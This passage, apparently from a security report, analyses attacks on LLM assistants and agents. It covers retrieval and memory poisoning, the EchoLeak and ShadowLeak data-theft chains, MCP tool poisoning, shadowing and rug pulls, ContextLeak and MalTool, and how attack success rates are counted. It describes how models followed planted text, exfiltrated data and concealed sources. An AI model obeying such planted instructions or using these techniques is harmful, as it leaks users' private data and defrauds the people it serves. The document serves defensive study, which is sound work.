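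Models also differ in how well they resist false text. *DisarmRAG* (2025) reports that poisoning is limited because models often correct retrieved text from their own knowledge. Its attack overcomes this more than 90% of the time, but only by modifying the retriever, which a document's author cannot do. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), the same 15 attacks succeeded seven times on GPT-5.3 (46.7%) and 14 times on Llama 4 (93.3%). That gap is large, though 15 attacks are too few to make small differences between models meaningful. Each attack needed a harmless-looking document and a second one that triggered it. The first document alone never produced malicious output, so an author using this method has to get both retrieved together.

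Newer systems search several times, reading the results and deciding what to look up next. According to *KidnapRAG* (2026), earlier poisoning attacks fail against such systems because a later search can expose the planted falsehood. The paper's own attack plants a sequence of documents that steers the model from one search to the next, so repeated searching also gives an attacker more places to intervene.

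### Falsehoods that contain no command

The fraudster could also have written a ticket without any instruction. It might contain an invented staff reply saying that customers with late orders now confirm their address on the redelivery page. The reply has the same form as a genuine one, and nothing in it addresses the assistant.

This difference affects which defences can work. A filter trained to recognise commands in retrieved text won't catch a false claim that contains no command. The providers' ranking of instructions doesn't help either, because it requires a model to treat retrieved text as information, and the model does this when it repeats the claim in the ticket. To catch the falsehood, the shop needs to know who wrote the paragraph or have a better source that contradicts it.

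PoisonedRAG offers a rough comparison of the two methods. On HotpotQA, where the search retrieved almost all the planted texts of both kinds, instructions succeeded 93% of the time and falsehoods 99–100%. The gap was much wider on Natural Questions, but the search also retrieved the instructions less often, so that result does not show that the model was less likely to follow them once retrieved.

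*DenialRAG* (2026) made a single false document more effective by having it mention the correct answer and deny it. If the model then reads the correct answer in a genuine document, the planted document has already given a reason to reject it. The paper also found that defences that reduced one style of attack often left another effective.

Opinions are even harder to check, because there is no correct answer to compare them with. Hu and colleagues planted texts about controversial questions and used a program to classify the tone of the answers. The share of negative answers from one model rose from 6% to 60%. Tone is a crude measure of bias. Still, a reader who wanted a balanced summary would have no obvious way to notice the slant.

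Zou and colleagues use "prompt injection" only for planted instructions, which is narrower than the NIST usage. A planted instruction can make the shop's assistant do something unrelated to the customer's question, such as search for other people's addresses. A falsehood can only change the answer or any action the assistant takes based on that falsehood. If the shop lets the assistant decide refunds from what it reads in tickets, an invented policy may be enough to get money from the shop.

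### EchoLeak: one email through every boundary

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and chat messages to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. An attacker could send an employee one email and receive confidential data from Copilot's context. In the threat model of *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the attacker can send mail to the company but has no account there and cannot query its Copilot.

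The attack had to work whatever the employee asked. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), Ravia, a member of the team, explains that an email on one topic would match only a few questions. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email with sections on several common office topics, so that when the system split it into chunks, many different questions would each be close to at least one chunk.

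The rest of the attack crossed a series of trust boundaries, which are points where a system should block untrusted material or keep it from using trusted data.

| Stage | What should have stopped the attack | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A classifier that looks for planted instructions | The email addressed its instructions to the human reader and never mentioned an AI |
| Copilot answers a question | A separation between outside mail and internal data | Copilot put both into the same context |
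| The model writes its reply | The model's treatment of the email as information only | The model followed the email and picked out sensitive data from elsewhere in the context |
| Copilot checks the reply | A filter that removes links to outside sites | The filter did not recognise another way of writing the same link |
| The browser displays the reply | A list of approved sites from which it may load images | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch an outside address on request |
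| The employee reads the reply | A reference to the documents behind the answer | The email asked the reader not to mention it, and the model complied |

The browser sent the data out as part of an image's address when it automatically loaded the image. The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee still had to ask Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email.

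Ravia calls the third failure an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company directed the model to data that the text's author had no right to see. He compares the model to a privileged program that an unprivileged one uses to reach protected resources, as happened with Hardy's compiler. The model's failure would have mattered much less if the attacker had been unable to get the data out.

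The four safeguards gave so little protection because Aim Labs studied each one until it found something that the safeguard missed. An attack that used all four weaknesses then had a close to 100% chance of getting through. If each safeguard had independently missed one attack in ten, only one in 10,000 would have got past all four.

Microsoft fixed the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no customers attacked this way.

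Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, but that word is too strong for a demonstration that no criminal is known to have used. Willison (2025), in a blog post on the disclosure, describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already found in a dozen products. Ravia had already argued that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at the malicious text or could steal only limited kinds of data. His company sells a product meant to prevent scope violations, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as new.

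Willison argues that a system is in danger whenever it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. This combination describes the fourth condition for data theft, and a designer can remove the danger by removing any of the three. It does not cover the fraudster's ticket, which works without access to private data because the customer types the password into the fake page.

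ShadowLeak, another 2025 attack, sent data out without using the victim's browser. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web, when the user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an email with visually hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address with that data in it. The agent made the visit from OpenAI's servers, so a list of approved image sites in the user's browser would have been irrelevant, and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the attack in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

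### Stored memory: one reading, many sessions

In EchoLeak, the email had to be in the context during the theft. If a system stores notes, an attack can continue after the original text has left the context. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that an attack could persist by causing an application to copy it into memory.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the mechanism formally. Let M_t be the state of the memory after session t, and x_t the user's request in that session. At the start of each session, the software retrieves

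c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

where ρ is whatever method the system uses to choose relevant notes. If the agent reads a planted text in session 3, the text becomes part of the record of that session. The software may write some of it into M_3 and retrieve it in session 4 or session 40.

A memory attack therefore has an extra condition, that the system stores the planted text, but the later conditions then have many chances to be met without further action by the attacker. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assistant stores a planted note after reading a document. In each later session, there is a 30% chance that it retrieves the stored note and, if it does, a 20% chance that the note changes its behaviour, so the attack has a 6% chance of success per session. Over 20 sessions, treated as independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.94^20, or about 71%. Multiplying this by the 10%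 chance of storage gives about 7% from a single reading, which is more than the 6% chance in any one session once the note is stored.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to store invented facts about their users. The researchers used general-purpose texts, so an attacker would not need to write a new one for each assistant. A false memory about a user's preferences could change which products the assistant recommends months later.

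A system's exposure to memory poisoning depends heavily on how often it writes and retrieves notes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that storing a lot and retrieving it readily makes agents better at long tasks but also exposes them to more poisoning. If a shop's assistant stored only order numbers and delivery preferences in fixed fields, it would have no field in which to save a planted paragraph, but it would also forget most of what customers told it.

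Some demonstrations rest on unlikely assumptions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, in which web pages planted instructions in an agent's memory. That attack needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, so a system that discards duplicates would stop it. The criticism doesn't apply to memory poisoning in general, since one well-matched note can be enough when the system retrieves it often.

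### What the author gives up and what they gain

A document's author gets far less feedback and fewer tries than an API user. EchoLeak's attacker would have known the attack had worked when the stolen data arrived. If none arrived, the attacker would not have known whether the classifier had blocked the email, the search had never returned it, or the employee was on holiday.

Attackers can make up for part of this by practising beforehand. Aim Labs had to see how Copilot responded while building its attack, so a criminal doing the same would probably have needed a Copilot account, though not one at the victim's company. Hu and colleagues practised on substitutes, without even an account of that kind.

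An attacker who writes a retrieved document gains the victim's permissions. Employees who trick their own Copilot can extract only what they could already open, but the sender of the EchoLeak email could have received anything in the employee's Copilot context. Similarly, a customer who persuades a shop's assistant to reveal an address from their own account learns nothing new, but someone who plants the same request in a support ticket could collect a different address each time the assistant retrieves it for another customer, if there is a way to send the results out.

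According to Ravia, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak, so companies that used Copilot had to wait for Microsoft to fix it.

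## People who control a tool the system calls

The company that runs the shop's parcel-tracking tool can put text in front of the model in every conversation, because the shop's software always includes the tool's description in the context. The fraudster in the last section needed a search to return the planted ticket. The fraudster's paragraph had a 5% chance of being retrieved and an 80% chance of arriving intact, so it reached the model in 4% of conversations about late orders. In the tool's description, the same paragraph would reach the model in all of them, 25 times as often. Some agents with hundreds of tools are an exception, because they search the descriptions and load only the relevant ones.

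Whoever controls a tool sees what the model sends to it, chooses the reply and sometimes runs a program on the victim's computer. The attacker may be the tool's developer or a criminal who has taken over the developer's account or servers.

### Four channels

In an honest description, the tracking tool takes a parcel number and returns a delivery status. If the company wanted to read customers' complaints, it could add to the description that accurate tracking requires the customer's full message. The model would have little basis for rejecting this claim, because the company presumably knows what its own tool needs.

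The company running the tool receives whatever arguments the model sends and can store them. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool normally cannot see the user's prompt or the agent's earlier steps unless the model passes them as arguments. An attacker who wants more than parcel numbers therefore needs a tool description that makes the model send more. The arguments also give the company feedback that a document's author lacks. If only parcel numbers arrive, the company can change the wording and try again.

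The tool's result enters the context just as the model is deciding about a refund. It could contain an instruction, which would be an indirect prompt injection like the one in the ticket, or it could report a delivered parcel as lost. A criminal with access to the company's servers could have accomplices order kettles and then make the tool confirm that every one went missing. Because the servers receive the arguments before they return a result, they could return accurate results for all other parcels, including any that the shop's staff used to test the tool.

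What the tool's code can do depends on where it runs. If it runs on the tracking company's server, the shop cannot inspect it, but the code cannot open the shop's files. If the shop installs the tool on its own machines, the staff can often read the code, but the code gets the agent's access to the file system. According to Hu and colleagues, an agent's memory, document collection and passwords are often stored there. Malicious code can take them without further help from the model.

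An attacker can also combine these channels. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (2025) studies such combinations using 114 purpose-built malicious servers and reports that existing defences are less effective against attacks that use several components of a tool.

### The Model Context Protocol and its marketplaces

In November 2024, Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets agents use outside tools and data. Hundreds of companies adopted it, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and its software package soon had over 3 million downloads a week, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

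Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, divide the system into hosts, servers and registries. A host is the application that contains the agent, such as Claude Desktop or the programming tool Cursor. A server is a program that offers tools to the host, and a registry lists servers for people to install. An operator who connects a service by hand usually writes the tool's description, but with MCP the server supplies it and the host passes it to the model, so an outside company's text enters the model's context by default.

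Other marketplaces offer skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with programs, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Hu and colleagues report that the registry mcp.so had more than 20,000 tools about a year after its launch, and that the skill marketplace SkillsMP collected over 934,000 entries within several months.

Sometimes the agent, not the user, chooses the tool. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes research by the security company Glow Labs on sessions in which a coding agent installed or suggested an outdated MCP server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from its training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the server. Glow Labs examined only sessions with an outdated server, so the figures do not show how often agents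 choose one. Models also invent package names. According to *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026), an attacker can register such a name and wait for an agent to install the package.

### Tool poisoning

On April 1, 2025, the security company Invariant Labs used the name "tool poisoning" for an attack in which someone plants instructions in a tool's description. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated the attack in Cursor with a tool that added two numbers. The agent followed instructions in the tool's description to read a configuration file and a private key on the user's computer and send their contents as an extra argument.

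Cursor showed the user a dialog to approve the call, but the dialog did not display the full argument, so the user could not see the stolen key. The attacker used the tool's description to obtain the key and the call's arguments to receive it. The tool's code only added the numbers, so a programmer who reviewed the code alone would have found nothing wrong.

Invariant Labs called this a critical vulnerability in MCP. Part of the problem was in Cursor, whose designers chose what the dialog showed, and any agent that reads a stranger's tool descriptions faces a similar risk even without MCP. Invariant Labs sells security products for agents and reported its demonstrations without a success rate, but it did identify text that few users ever saw. A companion post, *MCP tool poisoning* (2025), argues that tool descriptions influence the model's behaviour and reasoning and deserve the same scrutiny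 as untrusted code.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a legitimate server that sent emails and a malicious one that offered the adding tool. This time, the adding tool's description contained false information about how to use the email tool. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the email to the attacker instead. The attack, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing, did not require the agent to call the adding tool.

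Shadowing would be particularly confusing for the shop. If the tracking tool's description contained a false rule about where refunds should go, the shop's records would show only a call to its own refund tool. An engineer investigating the missing money would probably start with that tool, even though it had worked correctly. Willison says agents are so vulnerable to confused deputy attacks because the model trusts any convincing text.

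### Changes after approval

A user who has read and approved a tool's description may still be unsafe, because the server can change the description later. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull and compares it to an older problem on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository of Python software, where an attacker can publish a harmless package and add malicious code once others depend on it. The tracking company could supply an accurate description for six months, change it for one weekend and then restore it.

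Attackers have used delayed changes on real marketplaces. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) reports that the security company Zenity Labs found that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though a download count does not show how many people lost anything.

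Most attackers may not release a harmless version first. The security company OX Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers it reported on, 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, though some of these may have had harmless versions before July. Of the servers reported on, 67% ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where outsiders could not verify the code.

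### ContextLeak: a description that collects conversations

Invariant Labs wrote its tool descriptions by hand and included explicit orders. In *ContextLeak* (August 2026), Jia, Wang and colleagues trained a model to write descriptions without overt commands. These descriptions present the tool as a normal part of the agent's work and certain information as necessary for the tool to work properly.

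The researchers assume that the victim has already installed the malicious tool. The attacker knows which agent the victim uses and can test another copy of it as an ordinary user, but does not know the victim's requests, conversations or other tools. The researchers simulated 800 users with different requests and sets of tools, and had Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, propose names and descriptions for the malicious tool. They used reinforcement learning to improve the proposals. A proposal earned no reward if the agent ignored the tool, and a higher reward if the arguments the agent passed to it closely matched the information the attacker wanted. The researchers ran separate attacks for three kinds of information: the user's request, the earlier conversation and the list of installed tools.

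They then tested the descriptions on 200 new simulated users. The first row of the table shows results for an agent running the model the researchers had targeted during training. The other three rows show how well the attack transferred to other models.

| Agent's model | Chose the tool: request | Chose the tool: conversation | Chose the tool: tool list | Share of tool names sent, when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
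| Qwen-3-8B | 92% | 89% | 86% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 65% | 56% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 65% | 66% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 67% | 85% | 84% |

When an agent chose the tool, it usually passed on the user's request almost word for word. Assuming the attacker gets nothing when the agent ignores the tool, multiplying the last two columns gives the average share of tool names revealed, which was about 71% for GPT-5.1 (0.85 × 0.84) and 56% for Qwen-3-8B. Having a tool chosen is not enough to extract much information from the agent. An earlier attack, ToolHijacker, led Qwen-3-8B to choose its tool 69% of the time in the tool-list test but then received only 29% of the names, or about 20% overall.

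The test closest to a real deployment used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It had 20 tools, one of them malicious, and the attacker had trained only against an open model. Claude Code chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases, where random choice would give five, and usually passed it most of the earlier conversation. The lower rate may reflect a more resistant model, but it may also reflect the larger number of honest tools. The simulated users in training had only three to five, and Jia and colleagues found in the tool-list test that the attack became less effective as that number grew.

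Four detectors missed 97–100% of the malicious descriptions and flagged at most 2% of the honest ones. Filters have the same difficulty with a false statement in a retrieved document. The claim that a tool needs the whole conversation is a lie here, but it could be true of a translation tool.

Jia and colleagues also tested agents whose models had extra training against prompt injection, using either StruQ or SecAlign. In the test that targeted users' requests, StruQ reduced how often the agent chose the malicious tool from 43% to 8%, and SecAlign reduced it to 10%. The researchers attribute this mainly to damage to the models' general ability to use tools. But in harmless tests, the share of correct choices fell only from 18% to 15% with StruQ and 17% with SecAlign, though the quality of the arguments passed to the tools fell further. The original model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chose tools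 so poorly that the experiment is weak evidence of how either method would affect a capable agent.

The study used simulated users, and the tool's code was a harmless placeholder that sent nothing to an attacker. In most cases the malicious tool was the first and only one the agent called, so a real user might notice that the agent had not completed the task. An attacker who wanted to remain unnoticed would need the tool to do something useful as well.

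### MalTool: malicious code in a working tool

In a February 2026 paper, Hu and colleagues studied a tool's code rather than its description. Their attacker uploads a tool to a public marketplace and knows the protocols that agents use, but has no access to the victim's agent or tasks. The paper lists 13 kinds of harm. A tool might copy passwords or the agent's memory to the attacker, insert false records into that memory, encrypt files, or run calculations that slow the computer down.

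The researchers asked coding models to write a program for each kind of harm. Another program ran each result in a closed environment, checked that it worked and rejected it if it was too similar to an earlier one. This produced 1,300 standalone malicious tools. The researchers also inserted malicious functions into 5,727 real tools from three marketplaces. They ran 130 of these by hand, and all 130 caused the harm while still doing their advertised job.

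Safety training did not prevent the coding models from writing these programs. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro all produced working examples of every kind, at an average cost of 1.6 to 3.3 cents each. Some of the tasks were very simple, such as deleting a file or delaying a reply for a minute, so the result does not show that these models would write sophisticated malware as readily.

The researchers then ran six scanners on the altered tools and on harmless tools from 1,147 code repositories. The table shows each scanner's misses, averaged over the 13 kinds of harm.

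| Scanner | Altered tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Nearly 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 63% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 63% | 36% |
| Any of the six | 8% | 66% |

Flagging every tool that at least one scanner marked as suspicious caught 92% of the altered tools, but it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless repositories. The scanners might therefore have flagged many of the altered tools even before the researchers changed them. If a marketplace received 10,000 tools and 100 were malicious, its staff would have to check about 6,600 false alarms at these rates to find 92 malicious tools. They could not scan a tool's code if its maker offered the tool only through a remote server.

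Hu and colleagues write that a malicious tool needs users who install it, an agent that selects it and harmful code. Those conditions hold for the attacks they study, but Invariant Labs' tool for adding numbers had no harmful code, and the agent did not need to select it in the shadowing experiment. A marketplace that checked only for harmful code would have approved the tool.

### Real packages and the boundary with ordinary malware

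On November 17, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket disclosed the attack. The package had about 190,000 downloads a month. The malicious code ran whenever Python started on an affected computer, even if nobody used the toolkit, and collected passwords and access keys. PyPI blocked the first version, but the attacker still had permission to publish and uploaded the second.

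This attack was an ordinary software supply-chain compromise and did not depend on a model reading anything. It would have worked equally well in a map-drawing toolkit. The AI connection mattered only because agent developers were likely to install the package and have valuable keys on their machines.

In September 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of a plugin that gives OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, a long-term memory. According to SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*, which relays Socket's disclosure, the malware ran when the assistant started and again whenever a user's prompt caused the plugin to retrieve a memory. It searched for credentials, and the plugin also exposed users' prompts to the attacker. The malicious versions came from an account that had previously published legitimate ones, which suggests that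 someone had taken it over.

That attacker did not have to mislead the model either. The memory plugin normally handles users' prompts, so whoever controls it can read material that Jia and colleagues' attacker needed a deceptive description to obtain. A tool's controller gains less from deceiving the model when the tool legitimately needs more information.

The security company Straiker describes malicious skills, or agent add-ons, that emptied cryptocurrency wallets. Attackers published the skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for such add-ons, and promoted them from agent to agent on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The skills stored wallet keys in plain text and sent payments through services that the attackers controlled. Straiker judged about 5% of the ClawHub skills it analysed to be overtly malicious or dangerous enough to fall into a grey area.

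Such estimates depend on what the researchers count. Snyk, which also sells security software, found critical problems in 534 skills, or 13.4% of its sample, but its total includes skills whose makers exposed passwords through carelessness and may be victims themselves.

Even when a tool's controller is honest, a flaw in the tool can give an outsider some of the controller's powers. One of the outdated servers in Glow Labs' research lets an agent operate a web browser. Help Net Security reports that a flaw in this server allows a prompt injection to make the agent start any program on the user's computer, even if the user approved only web browsing. Glow Labs has not seen anyone exploit the flaw. An attacker who did so through a hostile web page would have what NIST calls resource control. The attacker could run commands but could not see the tool's other calls or change its description,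 and would lose access if the page were removed.

### Whether tool attacks are new

A sceptic could say that these attacks are the old problem of trusting other people's software. *Package security problems for AI agents* notes that MCP servers and skills travel through the same registries as ordinary packages and face the same threats from hijacked accounts and malicious uploads. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* traces how npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, gradually added protections such as compulsory two-factor login for its most popular packages, and argues that agent marketplaces have none of these protections. On this view, the marketplaces need to adopt known remedies, and a new theory of attacks is unnecessary.

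This is right about the Microsoft package and most of MalTool's programs. Hu and colleagues say that malicious tools differ fundamentally from traditional malware because an agent runs them as part of its work, but a user who runs an infected spreadsheet program also starts malware while doing ordinary work. The agent's memory is a new target, but a program that copies it to an attacker's server works like other spyware.

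The objection fails for the adding tool, whose code was harmless. Its maker needed no one else's account, so two-factor login would not have stopped the attack. A digital signature would only have confirmed that the description came from its real author. A reviewer could have found the attack only by considering whether the description could change the agent's behaviour.

OX Security's data suggest that such attacks also occur outside laboratories. It found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged, and code that ran on installation or import in 16%. Among the skills it flagged, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning and 44% contained instructions to send data out. None had code that ran on installation or import, so a check for such code would have missed them all. Infosecurity Magazine presents these figures as shares of the components that OX considered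 suspicious, not of confirmed attacks. OX also sells software that looks for such threats.

Someone who controls a tool can return false results without using malicious code or giving the model an instruction. For example, a tracking company could report delivered parcels as lost. Shops faced this kind of fraud long before they used language models, and they can still look for it by comparing the company's rate of lost parcels with those of other carriers.

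## How often attacks from each position succeed

If the shop can protect its assistant against only one group this year, it has to choose among customers, people whose text the search returns, and the tracking company. Published attack success rates are of limited help with this choice because researchers count different things, so the rates run from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same model. An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases after a stated number of attempts, in which the attacker reaches their goal.

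### Several rates from one test

Suppose the shop hires testers who make 100 attempts at each of ten goals. The middle column of the table shows how often the model did what the testers wanted. The last column shows how many of those attempts would still do harm if ordinary code checked every refund against the delivery records and paid only to the original card.

| Attacker's goal | Model complies, out of 100 | Harm remaining with the refund check |
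|---|---|---|
| A refund for a kettle that arrived | 15 | 0 |
| A refund to someone else's card | 6 | 0 |
| Another customer's address | 4 | 4 |
| A link to a fake login page in the reply | 3 | 3 |
| The system prompt | 2 | 2 |
| Five other goals | 0 each | 0 each |

The testers succeeded in 30 of 1,000 attempts, so the shop could report a success rate of 3%. They reached five of the ten goals at least once, or 50%. A study of 20 such shops might report 100% if it counted every shop where any attack worked. An attacker who picks one goal at random and makes ten independent tries has about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once. With the refund check, the 3% falls to 0.9% and the 50% falls to 30%, although the model is as easy to mislead as before.

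Figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 vary just as widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which people attacked Opus 4.5 and 12 other models with planted text. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest. Anthropic also tested the model as a browser agent.

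| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | Participants' attempts | 0.5% |
| Contest | Scenarios with at least one success | 35% |
| Rerun of successful contest attacks | Attacks that had worked on at least one model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Anthropic's browser test, model alone | Individual attacks by an adaptive attacker | 8.0% |
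| Anthropic's browser test, improved safeguards | Individual attacks by an adaptive attacker | 1.4% |

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what the system does, so its attempts tend to be better than those taken from a fixed list. Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and calculated the share of all attacks that succeeded. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could have been much higher.

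The Gray Swan results also show that the success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker succeeds. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance of success on each would give a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 100. The measured rates are lower, especially at 100 attempts. Hughes and colleagues' repeated jailbreaks also succeeded less often than independence would predict.

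Some success rates count people rather than attempts. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players and 11 challenges. About 98% of the players solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last, and defences with several steps hindered many of them. Players did better at manipulating the model's output (about 82.5%) than at extracting data (about 74.6%). The 98% means that the first challenge was easy for people who kept trying, not that 98% of their messages worked.

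### From AgentDojo to public contests

In 2024, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released AgentDojo, an early and widely cited test of indirect prompt injection. It puts a tool-calling agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no real damage, and tests whether instructions in outside data can divert it from the user's task. According to Dziemian and colleagues, AgentDojo does not cover coding agents or agents that operate a screen, and it can count an attack as a success even if the agent's reply reveals the attack. They also warn that fixed benchmarks soon test outdated attacks on outdated models.

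Contests pay people to find new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, including a medical office and a drug company. More than 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. At least one attack succeeded against every model in every scenario the organisers tested it on.

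The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them. A single attack from this set broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. Ten attacks broke nearly all the scenarios for most models. These rates are higher than 3.4% because the set leaves out the failures and many of the weaker successes, as would a collection of working attacks shared among criminals.

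The grading was imperfect. In one scenario, participants had to make an agent speak French, which its instructions forbade. One participant asked it to repeat "week-end" 100 times, and the automatic judge accepted the result because the word is also French. Other participants had successful attacks wrongly rejected and could appeal, ultimately to a person at AISI. The published examples don't show how much these errors changed the overall success rate.

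The 2026 contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe tested only indirect attacks. In each scenario, the participant wrote one fixed part of an email, file, web page or tool result that the agent was about to read. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls. To succeed, the participant usually had to make the agent both take a harmful action and give the user a final reply that showed no sign of the attack.

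The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. They could practise before submitting an attack for judging, and submitted only 67,634. Dividing successes by submissions instead of attempts gives a rate of 12.8%. The requirement to hide the attack also lowered the success rate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply also met the organisers' conditions in only about half of those cases, so the success rate against it was 8.5%, the highest in the contest.

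Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that called tools, 3.1% against agents that operated a screen and 2.5% against coding agents. The researchers suggest that their coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training. The scenarios also had different goals, so the gap doesn't show that the shop's assistant is twice as easy to mislead as its programmers' coding agent.

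Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what a real attacker could achieve in one turn, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. This is convincing for an attacker of average skill, but the rates include beginners and failed experiments, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often than average.

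In the rerun of successful attacks, the 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that an attacker who plans to publish a hostile page without knowing which assistants will read it would do best to practise on the most resistant model available.

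### What providers publish

Google's models appear in these outside tests, and the company has also described its own testing of them. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a scenario in which an agent can read and send email, and the user has mentioned private information, such as a passport number, earlier in the conversation. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker's address rather than only writing the summary.

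Google uses three automated attackers to improve the email. The first has a model propose new versions and revise them according to the estimated probability that the attack will work. The second adds random tokens and keeps those that raise this probability. The third uses only the agent's replies. Google then tries the email on varied conversations, so it has to work without the attacker knowing the private information. The test is deliberately harsh because the first two attackers receive probability scores that a stranger sending an email would never see. This makes it better for finding weaknesses than for predicting how often real emails would succeed. The post doesn't give any success rates.

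Anthropic publishes more numbers in its system cards, the documents in which providers report their tests of a new model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the results in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 and later those for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the results for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July.

| Model | Surface or test | Attempts allowed | Reported success rate |
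|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
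| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

The two rows on Gray Swan's general test can be compared directly, and Opus 5 did better. The coding rows can't be, because a stronger attacker or harder scenarios, rather than a more vulnerable agent, could explain why attacks on Anthropic's coding agent succeeded more often in May than in February. Similarly, the 5.5% for Opus 4.8 shows a large improvement over the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 within ten attempts only if both tests used the same attacks.

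Anthropic's browser result is compatible with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, though The Decoder contrasts the two. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what an agent might meet on the web, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The sample was not random, and attackers will look for pages unlike those in the test. An agent that reads thousands of pages a day could meet several successful attacks even at a success rate well below 1%, if enough of those pages were hostile.

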